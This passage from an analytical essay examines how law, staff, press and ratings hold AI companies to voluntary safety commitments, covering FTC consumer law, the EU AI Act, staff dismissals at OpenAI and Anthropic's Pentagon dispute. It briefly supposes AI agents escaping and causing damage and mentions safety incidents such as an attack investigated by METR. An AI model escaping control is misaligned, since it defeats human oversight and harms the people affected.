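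But a privacy policy protects the customer's data, whereas a promise to pause mainly protects other people. The comparison therefore works well for claims about how a company tested the product it is selling, but badly for promises about what it will do inside its laboratories. According to the commentary, most of the privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have rarely ruled on the FTC's reasoning.

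The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it. An AI company might therefore pay nothing until it breaks a second promise, when the penalty could be large. Members of the public can't sue under the FTC Act.

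The agency can also call a practice unfair, even if the company never promised to avoid it. According to the Federal Reserve, which applies the same standard to banks, the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. This might cover a company whose agents escape and do damage, but it wouldn't cover a company that ignores its own framework without causing such injury.

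Consumer law might even discourage some safety measures. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply the deception rule to companies that manipulate their AI systems "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) warns that the agency's approach could create uncertainty for companies with their own responsible-AI commitments. For example, if Larkspur quietly made its model less helpful on virology, it might be following its framework while misleading its customers. It could avoid most of the risk by disclosing the restriction.

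### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). A senior official told Reuters that the inquiry also covered METR, a non-profit that had investigated some of the incidents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

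On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked about security incidents and safeguards, and also requested marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, as it would need to in a deception case.

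On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming the companies. By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Infobae.

Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, so it takes the threat seriously. It also expects to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. If that is right, the inquiry is a poor deterrent to breaking commitments, because an investigation discourages broken promises only if a company can avoid it by keeping them. Anthropic was in an open dispute with the same administration over a limit it had refused to drop.

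Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law on the day the FTC sent its demands, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. Consumer law is best suited to this kind of claim because the people who relied on the statement also used the product.

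### Statutes that impose duties

A legislature can avoid these problems by requiring the conduct itself. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

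Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. The code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to comply with the Act.

SB 53 lets the company decide whether its framework is good enough, whereas under the EU AI Act the European Commission can decide that a framework falls short of the law. A company that weakens its framework therefore doesn't necessarily reduce its obligations under the Act. But enforcement depends on the AI Office being willing to challenge a large American company on a technical judgment, and the public sees only a summary of what the office receives.

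New York's RAISE Act follows California's model more closely. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The state attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own safety framework, and larger fines don't solve that problem. Audits could help, and Illinois has passed a law that requires them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes this argument for having an outside party check a company's conduct against its framework, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised such reviews. A review wouldn't show whether the framework was any good, but it would make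 a company's failure to follow it much harder to hide.

The European Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under the general-purpose rules by early December 2026, which isn't surprising after four months, since a case of this size usually takes years. There is therefore little evidence yet on whether any of these laws deters companies, although OpenAI did write a new framework for California and the EU. Rost rates accountability for the labs' voluntary commitments as "failing". He rates it as "strong" for US regulation of medical AI, because the Food and Drug Administration can demand evidence before a device is sold and withdraw the device afterwards. Of the new laws, only the EU's comes close to giving a regulator both powers.

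### Pressure from staff

Employees can deter a company from weakening its commitments because they see breaches that outsiders can't, and because the best researchers are hard to replace if they leave. In the earlier inequality, the first raises the chance of exposure and the second raises the company's loss if it is exposed.

OpenAI's leaving agreements were designed to keep former staff quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Less than a week after the news site Vox published details of the terms in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

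This is one of the clearest cases of public pressure changing a company's conduct. It was also an easy case, because the terms were in writing, they threatened every employee's savings, and dropping them cost OpenAI almost nothing. The same wave of departures didn't lead OpenAI to restore the Superalignment team or its computing power, which would have been expensive.

In the autumn of 2026, staff may have influenced more expensive decisions. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei called for a slower pace and both companies promised to admit evaluators. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

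Mowshowitz considers Coxon the tipping point, and the timing supports this. But the two chief executives had plenty of other reasons to act. Investigators had just published damaging reports on the Hugging Face attack, and more than 15 states and a US senator were examining OpenAI. Coxon's posts may have influenced when the companies responded more than whether they did.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is harder for the company to dismiss because he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 major launches. In the essay Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that specific rules and laws are not enough without a change in culture. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of this critique correct.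 If Robinson is right, adding more rules may not help much unless the culture also changes.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can only exert this pressure if they feel free to talk. On 11 September, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The 2024 reversal had evidently made a difference. Within about three weeks, OpenAI had fired him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

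OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, including in work involving an outside evaluator. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI gave no further details.

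Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking intellectual property. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes both, as well as Wang's warning to remaining employees that "you could be next".

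The two accounts could both be true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator badly needed to know. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being candid, and the company may have legal reasons not to explain.

Whatever the answer, remaining employees who aren't sure what the three did wrong will probably say less to METR than the rules allow. SB 53 is of limited help because its whistleblower protections cover reports to authorities and superiors, not conversations with outside evaluators. The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, urging the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. The company partly did so in November.

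### Customers, investors and the press

There is much less evidence that customers punish a weakened commitment. A business buying access to a model can quickly compare prices and test performance, but it would struggle to find out whether the developer's security measures cover the developer's own engineers. Some large customers also want fewer limits. Investors would find it hard to sue over a promise that a company weakened openly, and the change may even increase their returns.

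Press coverage has been more effective, especially when reporters could point to specific documents. Vox had OpenAI's exit agreements, and the journalists who asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card could name what Google had failed to publish. In both cases the company eventually did what its critics wanted, which required little of it. Coverage of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute had less effect. OpenAI kept to its own reading of the rule, and readers would have needed to study an appendix to know who was right.

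### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

A rating could save customers and journalists that work. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Its summer edition assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, using public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence available by 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each area against absolute standards, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

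| Company | Overall | Score (out of 4.3) | Previous grade | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
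| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic, which had removed its pause rule in February, kept its C+ and its first place in the institute's index, and Meta's grade rose. This may be fair, since the index measures much more than pauses and Anthropic had improved its disclosure. But a company reading the table would conclude that it would lose very little by dropping such a promise.

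The grades are also open to challenge. The reviewers' individual marks are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, said the approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own controls.

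Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies had answered it, whereas hardly any were interested at first. That response rate, five of nine, suggests that companies care about how they look, but it doesn't show that any company kept or restored a commitment because of its grade. The index's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse its retreat on pausing, but no new rule required the delays that Anthropic later made.

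### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic kept a different voluntary limit in 2026 despite strong reasons to drop it. The US Defense Department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February it refused the department's final demand and gave up a contract worth up to $200 million.

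The government's other measures threatened Anthropic more than the loss of the contract did. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered that case. Both rulings concerned the government's power to punish Anthropic, and no court ordered the company to keep its limits.

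A company that cared only about money would probably have accepted the department's terms, so the refusal is some evidence that voluntary commitments can survive pressure. But the company may have been protecting its reputation as well as acting on principle. The dispute was public, and its staff and many of its customers would have known about a retreat the same day. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend.

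In the same week, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Differences between the two commitments may help explain why it kept its contractual limits on military use but not the pause rule. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to give up the contractual limits, and agreeing would have been a single public act with an obvious meaning. The pause rule applied to a future situation, and Anthropic could change it in a long policy revision that also contained improvements. Its leaders also believed the pause rule had become a mistake, but they still believed in the limits on military use.

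Anthropic's limits on military use were narrow and hard to monitor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised its military work despite these limits, citing a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude in the strike, which reportedly killed around 120 children, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic could refuse to change the wording of its commitment, but it couldn't observe whether the military complied.

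### Whether Anthropic paid for dropping the pause

Critics sometimes claim that weakening a commitment has no commercial cost, and Anthropic's revenue seems to support them. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of about $14 billion in February 2026, the month it removed the pause rule. By the third quarter, the figure was $68 billion.

The published figures show that the change didn't ruin Anthropic, but they can't show that it cost the company nothing, because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned otherwise. If it would have reached $72 billion with the pause rule in place, weakening the rule cost it $4 billion a year, and the published figures would be the same. Anthropic also released much more capable models over those months, in a market that was growing very quickly.

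The Pentagon dispute makes the effect of the policy change even harder to isolate, since it began to dominate the news within days of the change. Some customers may have come to Anthropic because it had stood up to the government, and others may have left because of the supply-chain designation. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google wouldn't solve the problem, because both released models, faced scandals and weakened pledges of their own in the same period.

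Weakening a commitment may also hurt a company in ways that revenue doesn't show. Customers who disliked the change had few alternatives with a firmer promise, since the other leading companies had weakened theirs too. But researchers could turn down job offers, and officials could give less weight to the company's next promise. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently see value in a record of restraint. When their leaders called for stricter rules on 30 November, both pointed to their own voluntary pauses, according to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.
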